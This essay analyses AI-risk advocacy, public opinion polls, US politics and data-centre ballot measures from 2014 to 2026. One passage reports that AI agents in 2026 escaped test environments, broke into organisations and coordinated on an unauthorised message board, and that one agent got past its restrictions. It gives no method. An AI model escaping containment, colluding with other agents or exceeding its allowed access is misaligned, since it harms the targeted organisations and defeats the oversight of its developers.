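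MIRI did not try to build on that worry. In a strategy discussion that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky said civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own and he didn't expect this to change. He planned to gather people who would do the research themselves, not people "who are going to be influential on someone else". Muehlhauser mentioned outreach only as one of several things MIRI was testing in small pilot projects. Jacob Steinhardt, a critic of the plan, pointed out that designing AI for safety from the ground up would reduce the technical work but require much more outreach.

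In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) listed the reasons Grace had heard for not trying to slow AI down. One was that a slowdown might affect only the United States and the more careful companies, leaving the lead to others. Another was that the companies' researchers were friends of the safety researchers, and their goodwill was useful. Others were that regulators didn't understand advanced AI, and that it was practically impossible to convince AI professors, let alone a large part of humanity. Grace thought many of these reasons were at least somewhat wrong, and agreed with another writer that the subject was under a "quasi-taboo". She also found it odd that people willing to attempt a perfectly safe superintelligence dismissed public persuasion as too ambitious.

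In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a long-time reader of LessWrong, a forum used by much of the AI alignment field, asked why nobody had prepared for public attention. The replies gave further reasons. One person said that the field had been tiny, that ordinary people cared far more about the economy and health care, and that any media plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. Another had expected the quality of debate to fall once the subject went mainstream, and had chosen to advise people who make important decisions. A third said that the field's thinkers had so little faith in public debate that they sometimes discouraged others from broad outreach. These recollections may be self-serving, but they agree with what MIRI and Grace had published earlier.

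### November 2022 to November 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March | FLI publishes a letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 31 March | Italy's privacy regulator announces a temporary block on ChatGPT |
| 1 May | The *New York Times* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has left Google and is warning about the technology |
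| 16 May | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asks a Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) publishes a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| 21 July | Seven AI companies promise the White House that they will test their models |
| 25 July | Two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testify in the Senate with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic |
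| 30 October | President Biden signs his executive order |
| 1–2 November | Britain hosts an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park |

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the pause letter, though no major company paused. Fewer people signed the CAIS statement, but they included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Biden's order required companies to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but his successor revoked it in January 2025. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "catastrophic" harm.

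Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles mentioning AI from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They found that coverage rose about tenfold, focused increasingly on experts and political leaders, and more often linked AI with danger. Most people's knowledge of the new models must have come from such coverage, since a Pew survey in March 2023 found that 58 per cent of American adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 14 per cent had tried it.

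### What the polls recorded

Three polling organisations each asked their own question about AI more than once. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) covers general unease. Monmouth asked whether AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race.

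| Pollster | What the figure measures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (August 2023) |
| Monmouth University | At least somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | 44% (April 2015) | 55% (January 2023) |
| YouGov | At least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (November 2023) |

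Pew's figure had also been 37 per cent in November 2021, so concern was flat for a year and then rose by 14 points in eight months. Greater awareness alone doesn't explain this. In December 2022, concern was 31 per cent among people who had heard a lot about AI and 39 per cent among those who had heard a little. If news coverage had only moved people from the second group into the first, concern should have fallen slightly. Instead it rose by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and 19 points among those who had heard a little, so either what people were hearing or AI itself had changed.

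Fear of extinction followed a different course. YouGov ran its first poll on 3 April, less than two weeks after FLI posted its letter. Over the next seven months Hinton left Google, CAIS published its statement and governments met at Bletchley. But in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a survey of 1,989 adults on 20 November, concern was three points lower than in April. By December 2024 YouGov found it had dropped to 36 per cent. The best-known warnings of extinction therefore produced no lasting rise in the share of Americans who feared it.

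The letter might still have raised concern in the days before the first poll. In that poll, YouGov also mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction, which could have inflated the result. YouGov repeated the poll a week later without that introduction and got the same 46 per cent. When it listed nine possible causes of extinction, AI came fifth, well behind nuclear weapons and world war at 66 per cent each and just behind a pandemic and climate change.

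Monmouth's second survey, in late January, came before GPT-4 and the letter, so neither can explain the 11-point rise in fear for the species. ChatGPT might, since 60 per cent of respondents had heard of such products. But the share who thought AI would do more harm than good had barely moved since 2015 (42 per cent, then 41), and neither had the share who thought it would hurt jobs (72 per cent, then 73). If ChatGPT had made people fear for the species, it would probably have made them fear for their jobs too, though that fear was already so common that it had little room to grow. Some of the rise may have come from films, books and interviews with Musk over the previous eight years. Two surveys are too few to show whether the rise was gradual or sudden.

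The longest set of questions comes from the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI and animals. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared answers from 2021 with those of 1,169 American adults in April and May 2023. Only nine of 93 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, including rises in how threatening people found AI and in how often they came across stories about it. Most opinions about AI therefore stayed much the same after ChatGPT and the pause letter, although many of the questions concerned the moral treatment of sentient machines, which neither was about.

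The level of concern in any one of these polls means little. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* reported in May 2023 that 61 per cent of Americans agreed that AI threatened humanity's future, but that question was broader. The pollsters also disagreed about which age groups were more worried. Monmouth, which telephoned a random sample, found that 61 per cent of people over 55 were worried, compared with 46 per cent of those under 35. YouGov, which surveys online volunteers, found that 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 per cent of those over 64.

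Support for a pause was high from the start. YouGov's first poll put it at 69 per cent, and a second a week later at between 57 and 61 per cent, depending on the wording. Adding the critics' arguments made almost no difference. With a more neutral question, Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. In August 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI down, according to Benton Institute (2023), though that poll was commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, which wants more regulation. Hardly anyone can have had a settled opinion on a pause within days of the proposal, but the answers suggest that campaigners would meet little public resistance, which Grace's acquaintances had not expected.

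### What the products explain

The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 best explains why attention rose when it did. FLI had published a letter with eminent signatories in 2015, and no important law followed. In 2023 it published another, with some of the same signatories, and within days a reporter asked about it at a White House briefing. FLI was better known by then and was asking for more, but the biggest difference was that journalists and politicians could now talk to ChatGPT themselves.

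Some experts also changed their minds because of the products. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. His warning probably carried weight because a respected person was taking responsibility for an alarming judgement, which is the reason Grace gave in her reply to Yudkowsky. But he would very probably not have given that warning in 2019. FLI also needed GPT-4 to define what it wanted companies to stop.

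They also explain the breadth of the concern. Italy's regulator acted over privacy and the protection of children, without any prompting from people worried about extinction. In Monmouth's survey, 65 per cent thought it very likely that students would cheat with programs like ChatGPT, and in Pew's, 53 per cent said AI did more to hurt than to help people keep their information private. In YouGov's second poll, 63 per cent of regular users of AI tools worried about extinction, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. Experience may have frightened the regular users, but younger people in that sample were more worried than older people, and they are also more likely to use the tools.

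A popular movement can't have caused the rise, because such a movement barely existed. Street protests were small. *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* dates a well-known one outside Meta to 29 September 2023, almost eight weeks after Pew had measured the increase.

### What earlier advocacy explains

Barnett's claim that there was no special push is much weaker. He cited the pause letter and the extinction statement as signs that society was waking up, but campaign groups organised both. Dan Hendrycks, who directs one of those groups, CAIS, said in the LessWrong discussion that even before ChatGPT existed he had expected a flood of interest and planned for it, partly because anxiety about AI was spreading among well-connected people he met at a rich person's party. During 2022 he cut back his technical research to write for wider audiences, and he held back one finished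 paper for months so that he could publish it when GPT-4 came out. He was describing his own foresight after events had proved him right, but the projects he listed did exist.

By one campaigner's account, others in the field had advised FLI against publishing the pause letter, so the push was not a joint effort by the whole field. Yet FLI and CAIS both relied on years of advocacy among elites by others. Musk, Russell and Bengio had signed FLI's 2015 letter. Amodei had taken part in MIRI's strategy discussion as a sceptic. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. CAIS could get the heads of three leading companies to sign a sentence about extinction because those executives had known the argument for years. Without that history, critics of ChatGPT would probably have talked mostly about cheating, privacy,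 jobs and false information, as many did anyway.

This earlier work also influenced government policy. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits an "inside game" of expert advocacy with Biden's order and Britain's new AI safety institute. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had played a large part in drafting the order's reporting rules. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a long-time funder of work on AI risk. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded a centre for AI policy in Washington in 2018. Britain chose Ian Hogarth to run its AI taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had just published an essay against the race to build "God-like AI". As in Kingdon's policy windows, officials drew on what was already available, which here included people as well as proposals.

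Advocacy and products are also harder to separate than the dispute over Barnett's claim suggests, because early warnings about AI helped create OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Musk and Altman helped found it in 2015, partly because they feared what others would do with the technology. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who thought OpenAI's work could kill everyone, but the company's founders did take such warnings seriously. Crediting ChatGPT with the attention of 2023 therefore gives some indirect credit to the people who warned about AI.

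The polls can't be used to separate the effect of the models from the effect of the warnings. GPT-4 and the pause letter came out eight days apart, and none of the three pollsters repeated its question in between. The models and the warnings also reached most rich countries at about the same time, so AI offers no comparison like the one between Europe and America over GM food.

Officials' plans before ChatGPT give some idea of what they would have done without the campaigners. The European Commission had already proposed its AI Act, and in October 2022 the White House had published a set of principles on privacy, discrimination and unsafe automated systems. Much of Biden's order continued that work. Chatbots would almost certainly have led to more rules of this kind anyway, but nothing in either document suggests that officials were about to require developers to report models solely because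 of the computing power used to train them, or to hold a summit on catastrophic risk.

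## Artificial intelligence, 2024 to 2026: campaigns, incidents and the midterm elections

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and companies no longer had to report their safety tests to the government. AI had played little part in the election he had just won, so revoking the order probably lost him little support. The advocates who had helped to shape it knew officials and experts, but they had no large group of voters who would mind losing the order.

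They had also lost in California. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against disasters. The lobbying arm of CAIS backed the bill, and much of the industry opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

The federal government then moved against the states' AI rules as well. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December Trump signed an order intended to limit such laws anyway. The day before, he told technology executives that his administration was "committed to total dominance in technology" (Fortune, 2025).

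Transformer reported in late 2025 that the European Union was about to weaken and delay parts of the AI Act it had already passed. A measure that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The time from proposal to binding policy can therefore grow even after a law has passed, and campaigners who stop at that point may lose part of what they won.

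### Campaigners turn to the public

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of its research, a large change for a group that had always sought researchers rather than supporters. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to stop its development. The book became a bestseller, and Soares toured to promote it. In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely.

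Street protests also became more frequent, but they stayed small. During 2025 a handful of activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike, most of them outside AI companies' offices. Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind in London, told Transformer that one-day protests put no pressure on a company and that he wanted to be "actually annoying". In March 2026 he organised a march in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, in a city with a long history of much larger protests.

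Others tried to reach people online. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, trains video creators on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram to talk about AI risk. CAIS hired John Sherman, a television producer, to direct its public engagement, but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He later said he regretted the remark. Sherman had known nothing about AI until 2023, when reading a magazine article by Yudkowsky led him to become a full-time campaigner.

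On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a protest group that prohibits illegal activity. PauseAI immediately condemned the attack. Leicht had warned that this kind of association would discredit the experts. But many people outside the field cheered the attacker on social media, and large majorities still told pollsters that autumn that they wanted the government to keep AI under control. The attack may have hurt the campaigners' standing in Washington, but it can't have turned most of the public against regulation.

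The best-known appeal of 2026 was "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published in September. He asked AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and to coordinate their pace, and he asked governments to cooperate with each other. Altman said he agreed. Like the biologists' letter of 1974, the appeal for restraint came from within the field, and it was harder to dismiss than a protest. But a laboratory could comply with the 1974 letter the same day, while most of what Amodei wanted depended on his competitors or on foreign governments. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators.

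### Political money

Each side of the regulation debate also had its own network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million, much of it from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has received at least $20 million from Anthropic, favors stronger safeguards. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

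Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced models. When he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted stricter rules.

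In the general election, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. The exception was South Carolina, where super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The counter-campaign seems to have done little to lower public concern, and in South Carolina it gave Andrews something to attack.

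### Data centres and electricity bills

Andrews's nickname for Graham referred to data centres, which are warehouses full of computers. Companies were building hundreds of very large ones to train and run AI, and a single site can use as much electricity as a city. Data centres were probably the most obtrusive effect of AI, because residents can see them, hear their cooling fans and read about the power company's plans for new lines, and they get an electricity bill every month.

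Data centres quickly became a political issue, with little help from people who feared superintelligence. Another Fortune article described the state elections of November 2025, in which Mikie Sherrill won the governorship of New Jersey after promising, among other things, to make data centres help pay for the grid. In Georgia, two Democrats unseated Republicans on the commission that sets electricity prices. In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted on what Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) called the first ballot measure of its kind. Two thirds of voters chose to require voter approval for large tax deals of the sort that data centres use.

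The Port Washington measure did need campaigners, and a residents' group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, collected the signatures. In Trenton, Ohio, Barry Blankenship started a group after developers proposed two projects near his home, and a statewide coalition of lawyers and volunteers helped more than a dozen Ohio communities to draft their measures. Organised neighbours are advocates too, but these neighbours organised in response to a specific building and had a town council to lobby, much like the residents of Cambridge in 1976.

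Opposition to data centres appears to have risen sharply. Brookings (2026) reports that a September 2025 poll by Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy, found 44 per cent of the public in favour of data centres and 42 per cent opposed. In August 2026 Heatmap found 75 per cent opposed, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The second figure was about data centres in people's own communities. If the first was about building them in general, part of the rise comes from the different question, because people often accept things that they would not want next door.

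The wording of poll results has also changed as others repeated them. In the spring of 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own area. By November, Slade, Stockton and colleagues, who write for More Perfect Union, an outlet that campaigns against large companies, had turned this into 70 per cent who "disapprove of data centers" in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. A Reuters/Ipsos survey that year asked a more general question, and 64 per cent did not think building data centres rapidly was a good thing. It also found that 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise their electricity prices.

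### Jobs and runaway agents

Fear of losing jobs was already common in 2015, and by 2026 there was more to prompt it. That August, Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford estimated that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared that AI would take over their trade after they had spent years learning it and borrowed to pay for the training.

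At an event where Mamo also spoke, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that AI executives had made these anxieties worse by warning in public about job losses (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). If he is right, some of the fear came from people who were building AI and expected it to succeed. Their statements are hard to classify as either advocacy or the default response, because a forecast of mass unemployment is also a claim about how capable the product is.

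The incidents closest to what Yudkowsky and others had predicted began in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could break into computers. The agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI paused much of the work on its most capable models after another agent got past its restrictions.

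These incidents were warning shots by almost any definition, because AI systems had caused limited harm that suggested a larger danger. The companies and Hugging Face disclosed them, so no campaigner had to persuade anybody that they had happened. But earlier advocates had helped to create one of the organisations that could explain what the agents had done, since METR grew out of a research group formed to study the risk of losing control of AI. Birkland's work on focusing events suggests that this earlier advocacy mattered.

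### What the public feared by the autumn of 2026

In October 2026 a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 62 per cent of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind. The figure had been about the same in August 2025, before Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the San Francisco march, the break-ins and Amodei's essay, although the break-ins and the campaigns should have raised it.

The two polls may not have covered the same group. Reuters/Ipsos usually questions all adults and reports voters separately, so if the earlier figure covered all adults, voters' views could have shifted by several points without the comparison showing it. A large rise would still be hard to miss, and one was possible because more than a third of voters did not agree. People who already agreed may have become more certain or begun to think about the issue more often, which a question of this kind cannot measure.

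The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked different questions in September. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* gives the results:

- 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow.
- About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers.
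- About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.
- 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

The answer about human control is only weak evidence that the public endorses what MIRI has argued for twenty years. Few people would tell a pollster that keeping machines under human control is unimportant, and agreeing requires no sacrifice. The question also doesn't measure how likely respondents think it is that control will fail. The answers about innovation and China are more useful because they show that respondents were not simply agreeing with everything, and that they rated the government's main reasons for going faster well below the reasons for going slower.

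Both Democrats and Republicans worried about AI, although about three quarters of Democrats thought it was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on the subject. Americans were not yet nearly as divided over AI as they had been over climate change by the time Congress first voted on the climate issue.

Shortly before the election, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters in a study opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Their view roughly matched what FLI's statement had asked for a year earlier. As in 2023, campaigners did not face much public resistance to their demands, but they lacked people who would act on their agreement.

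### Forty wins and one per cent

On 3 November 2026 Americans elected a new House of Representatives, a third of the Senate and many state governments. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side that wanted to limit the centres won 40. The exception was a proposed review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota.

Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, surveyed voters after the election and said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the factors that drove their vote. But according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*, CNN's voter poll found that 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote, and NBC reported that 56 per cent called them a crucial or major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners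 in the 2026 elections* (2026) also gave a figure of over half.

The television figures cannot corroborate one another because the networks all used the same survey in 2026, the Voter Poll by the research company SSRS, as *2026 United States elections* explains. CNN's 23 per cent apparently covers only the respondents who chose the strongest answer, and NBC's 56 per cent includes them. This leaves two surveys to reconcile rather than four.

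The two polls asked different questions. The Voter Poll let people rate how much each issue mattered and call as many issues crucial as they liked. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* reports that 62 per cent of people who voted for a Democratic House candidate called corruption crucial and 59 per cent called the cost of living crucial. Fewer than three in ten of them said the same about data centres. Buchanan's description suggests that his firm made AI compete with every other issue to be a voter's main reason, and very few issues do well on a question like that. The Voter Poll also asked people to choose the country's top issue from a list, but the list did not include AI.

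Voters could decide on the ballot measures without weighing AI against other issues. A voter in Trenton could oppose a data centre and still choose her congressman based on food prices. The table orders the questions by how much AI had to compete with other issues in each.

| Source | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Local ballot measures, November 2026 | Whether to limit or support data centres here | Opponents won 40 of 41 |
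| Gallup, spring 2026 | Whether they would oppose an AI data centre in their area | About 70% opposed |
| Voter Poll, November 2026 | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | 56% crucial or major, 23% crucial |
| Cygnal, November 2026 | What drove their vote | 1% AI |
| Gallup, July 2026 | The country's most important problem, with no list | Under 1% named advancing technology |

These results are compatible, much like those of the imaginary poll about battery gas, in which two thirds of people were worried but hardly anybody thought of the subject unprompted. The AI vote lies between 1 and 23 per cent, depending partly on what counts as a vote about AI. A voter furious about her electricity bill could honestly say both that the cost of living drove her vote and that data centres were crucial to it. In August, Cygnal's *Poll* (2026) had listed data centres among the forces shaping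 the electorate, along with distrust and economic frustration.

The places that voted on data centres were also unusual. Most had a project nearby, and Ohio alone accounted for about half of the measures. Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on local limits, a tiny fraction of the national electorate. They counted 47 measures, while Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41. Slade and colleagues' totals are less dependable, because they say that all but one of the 47 measures passed, then say that 44 passed and that officials were still counting votes on eight.

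### Whether it changed who won

Some Democrats and journalists concluded that data centres had decided races. Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign" in an interview for *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio campaigned against data centres and beat Republican incumbents.

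Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tried to measure the effect. Its journalists had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were "AI boosters". That figure alone doesn't show that boosters did worse, because nearly all the losers would be boosters if nearly all House Republicans were. Newsweek would also have to give the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, preferably in equally close districts.

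There is better evidence that party mattered more than any position on AI. In the closest races, most of the Republicans either super PAC network supported lost, including those Public First had backed as supporters of regulation. Of those who voted for a Democratic House candidate, 98 per cent disapproved of Trump. Most Republican voters, too, opposed a new data centre in their area, CBS News found, but most of them still voted Republican.

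Even so, AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, counted $173 million of general-election advertising about data centres, almost all of it negative. Democrats and their allies paid for most of this advertising, and the total was more than twice what the AI super PACs spent over the whole cycle. The advertising must account for part of the 56 per cent who called the issue a major factor, since voters who saw the same complaint every evening for two months were more likely to do so. But the concern came before the advertising. Opposition was already at 70 per cent in the spring, and campaign consultants generally pick subjects that have tested well.

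Politicians also responded before anybody voted. Mamo noted that governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Trump kept defending data centres, though PBS reported that he admitted they needed "a little public relations help".

### The risks that became salient

Very little of this concerned loss of control over AI, the danger that MIRI had spent about twenty years warning about. In WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), Ohio voters talked about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials who had negotiated in secret. A 2025 international survey by Seismic, a group that studies opinion on AI, had found that existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. The July break-ins, which were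 the best evidence yet for that risk, were not among the main campaign topics that Newsweek listed.

Other harms that people could see for themselves drew more public concern, again without needing a movement. WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) describes a survey of Connecticut, New York and New Jersey by Sacred Heart University and GreatBlue Research. More than seven in ten voters were concerned about misleading political content made with AI, and more than half thought they had come across AI-made content during the campaign. Slightly more Republicans than Democrats were concerned.

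This is close to what Leicht had predicted, and it fits Zucker's work on obtrusive issues. But opposition to data centres may have partly reflected broader worries about AI, since a town can refuse a building permit but cannot vote on superintelligence. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to it. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some suspected that companies would use them for surveillance. Mamo thought voters felt that the world was "less and less in their control", rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done.

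Some campaigners want to connect the fear of extinction with the fear of high bills. Alex McCoy, of the group Humans First, told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are the "symptoms", and that the disease is a small group of unaccountable billionaires and executives. On his view, both fears are about the same people. Senator Bernie Sanders, a leader of the popular backlash against the AI companies, also talks to people who warn of extinction, and in February 2026 he visited Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley.

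Whether such an alliance would reduce the risk of losing control of AI depends on which measures it gets passed. Goldman Sachs warned investors that moratoriums could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. A delay on that scale would slow the training of larger models, at least for companies that could not build elsewhere, which is roughly what PauseAI wants. A rule that makes data centre developers pay for new power lines could satisfy voters' demands on electricity, but it would not make the models less dangerous or require anyone to test whether an agent can escape from its developer.

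### What became law

The local measures were narrower than the headlines suggested. By Bonatesta's count, voters approved 27 limits or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that favoured data centres. The 27 included five complete bans, twelve partial ones and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that several apply only above a threshold, such as 25 megawatts, and that state law often protects projects that already have permits. It also predicts that existing data centres will become more valuable because they will face less competition. In Ohio, where developers have planned or begun more than 200 projects, most of those with permits will go ahead.

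The laws about catastrophic risk, by contrast, came from elite advocacy, helped by a public that was broadly in favour but not paying much attention. In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder successor to the California bill he had vetoed. The new law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Bores's RAISE Act does much the same in New York. The state settled the act's final form in the spring of 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Legislators and specialist groups had worked on both bills for a long time, and each state had passed its bill before data centres became a national issue or any AI agent had broken into a company.

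Congress passed nothing comparable in 2026. Late in the campaign Republicans proposed a Ratepayer Protection Act, intended to stop households from paying for the power lines that data centres need. It failed, and its sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, lost his seat to Brown. On 29 September, two months after the break-ins became public and five weeks before the election, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that promises internal controls and outside auditors. It gave both sides an agreement to cite before the vote, but it has no legal force and the companies can leave it at any time.

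The election has so far changed expectations more than laws. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, and Trump can veto its bills. International Business Times, summarising other outlets' reporting, said that Democrats would probably start by investigating the companies and that broad federal regulation was unlikely soon. OpenAI reportedly plans to call its data centres "AI compute campuses". Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on new data centres in Texas, which has more than 400. Conserve Ohio, the coalition behind many of that state's measures, is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment to ban large data centres. Two more towns, Clarksville in Arkansas and Mandan in North Dakota, scheduled votes for December.

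## What messages about AI risk do to opinion in experiments

Randomised experiments can show whether a message changes people's minds. Polls cannot, because campaigns, news and new products reach people at the same time. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read a message, something else or nothing, and then ask everyone the same questions. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their answers comes from either the message or chance, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference chance would produce.

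Results look much more impressive without a comparison group. In a campaigner's own pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, 100 people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79 per cent then said it had made them more concerned. But people who have just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at a Harvard book talk, was more careful because it asked people their views before and after the talk. It still had no comparison group, and people who go to a talk about extinction are an unusual audience.

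Even a good experiment differs from a campaign. Researchers usually pay people to read a message once, but in ordinary life people might scroll past it, see it twenty times or hear an AI company's reply. Most researchers ask their questions within minutes of the reading, as Kahan's team did with nanotechnology, so they can't tell how long an effect lasts. They also learn little about salience, because anyone who has just read about AI has it in mind, and few check whether people do anything afterwards.

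### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Critics of the 2023 warnings said that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already doing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. Some participants read the headlines and opening paragraphs of five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

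The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, a few would pass by chance, so they adjusted for this. An asterisk marks results that did not pass the adjusted test.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
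| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

Only the fall of 0.42 fits the critics' theory. It narrowly missed the adjusted threshold for statistical significance, and there was no such fall in the larger June experiment. In February, the extinction headlines even made people slightly more convinced that AI could do immediate harm. In every group in June, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

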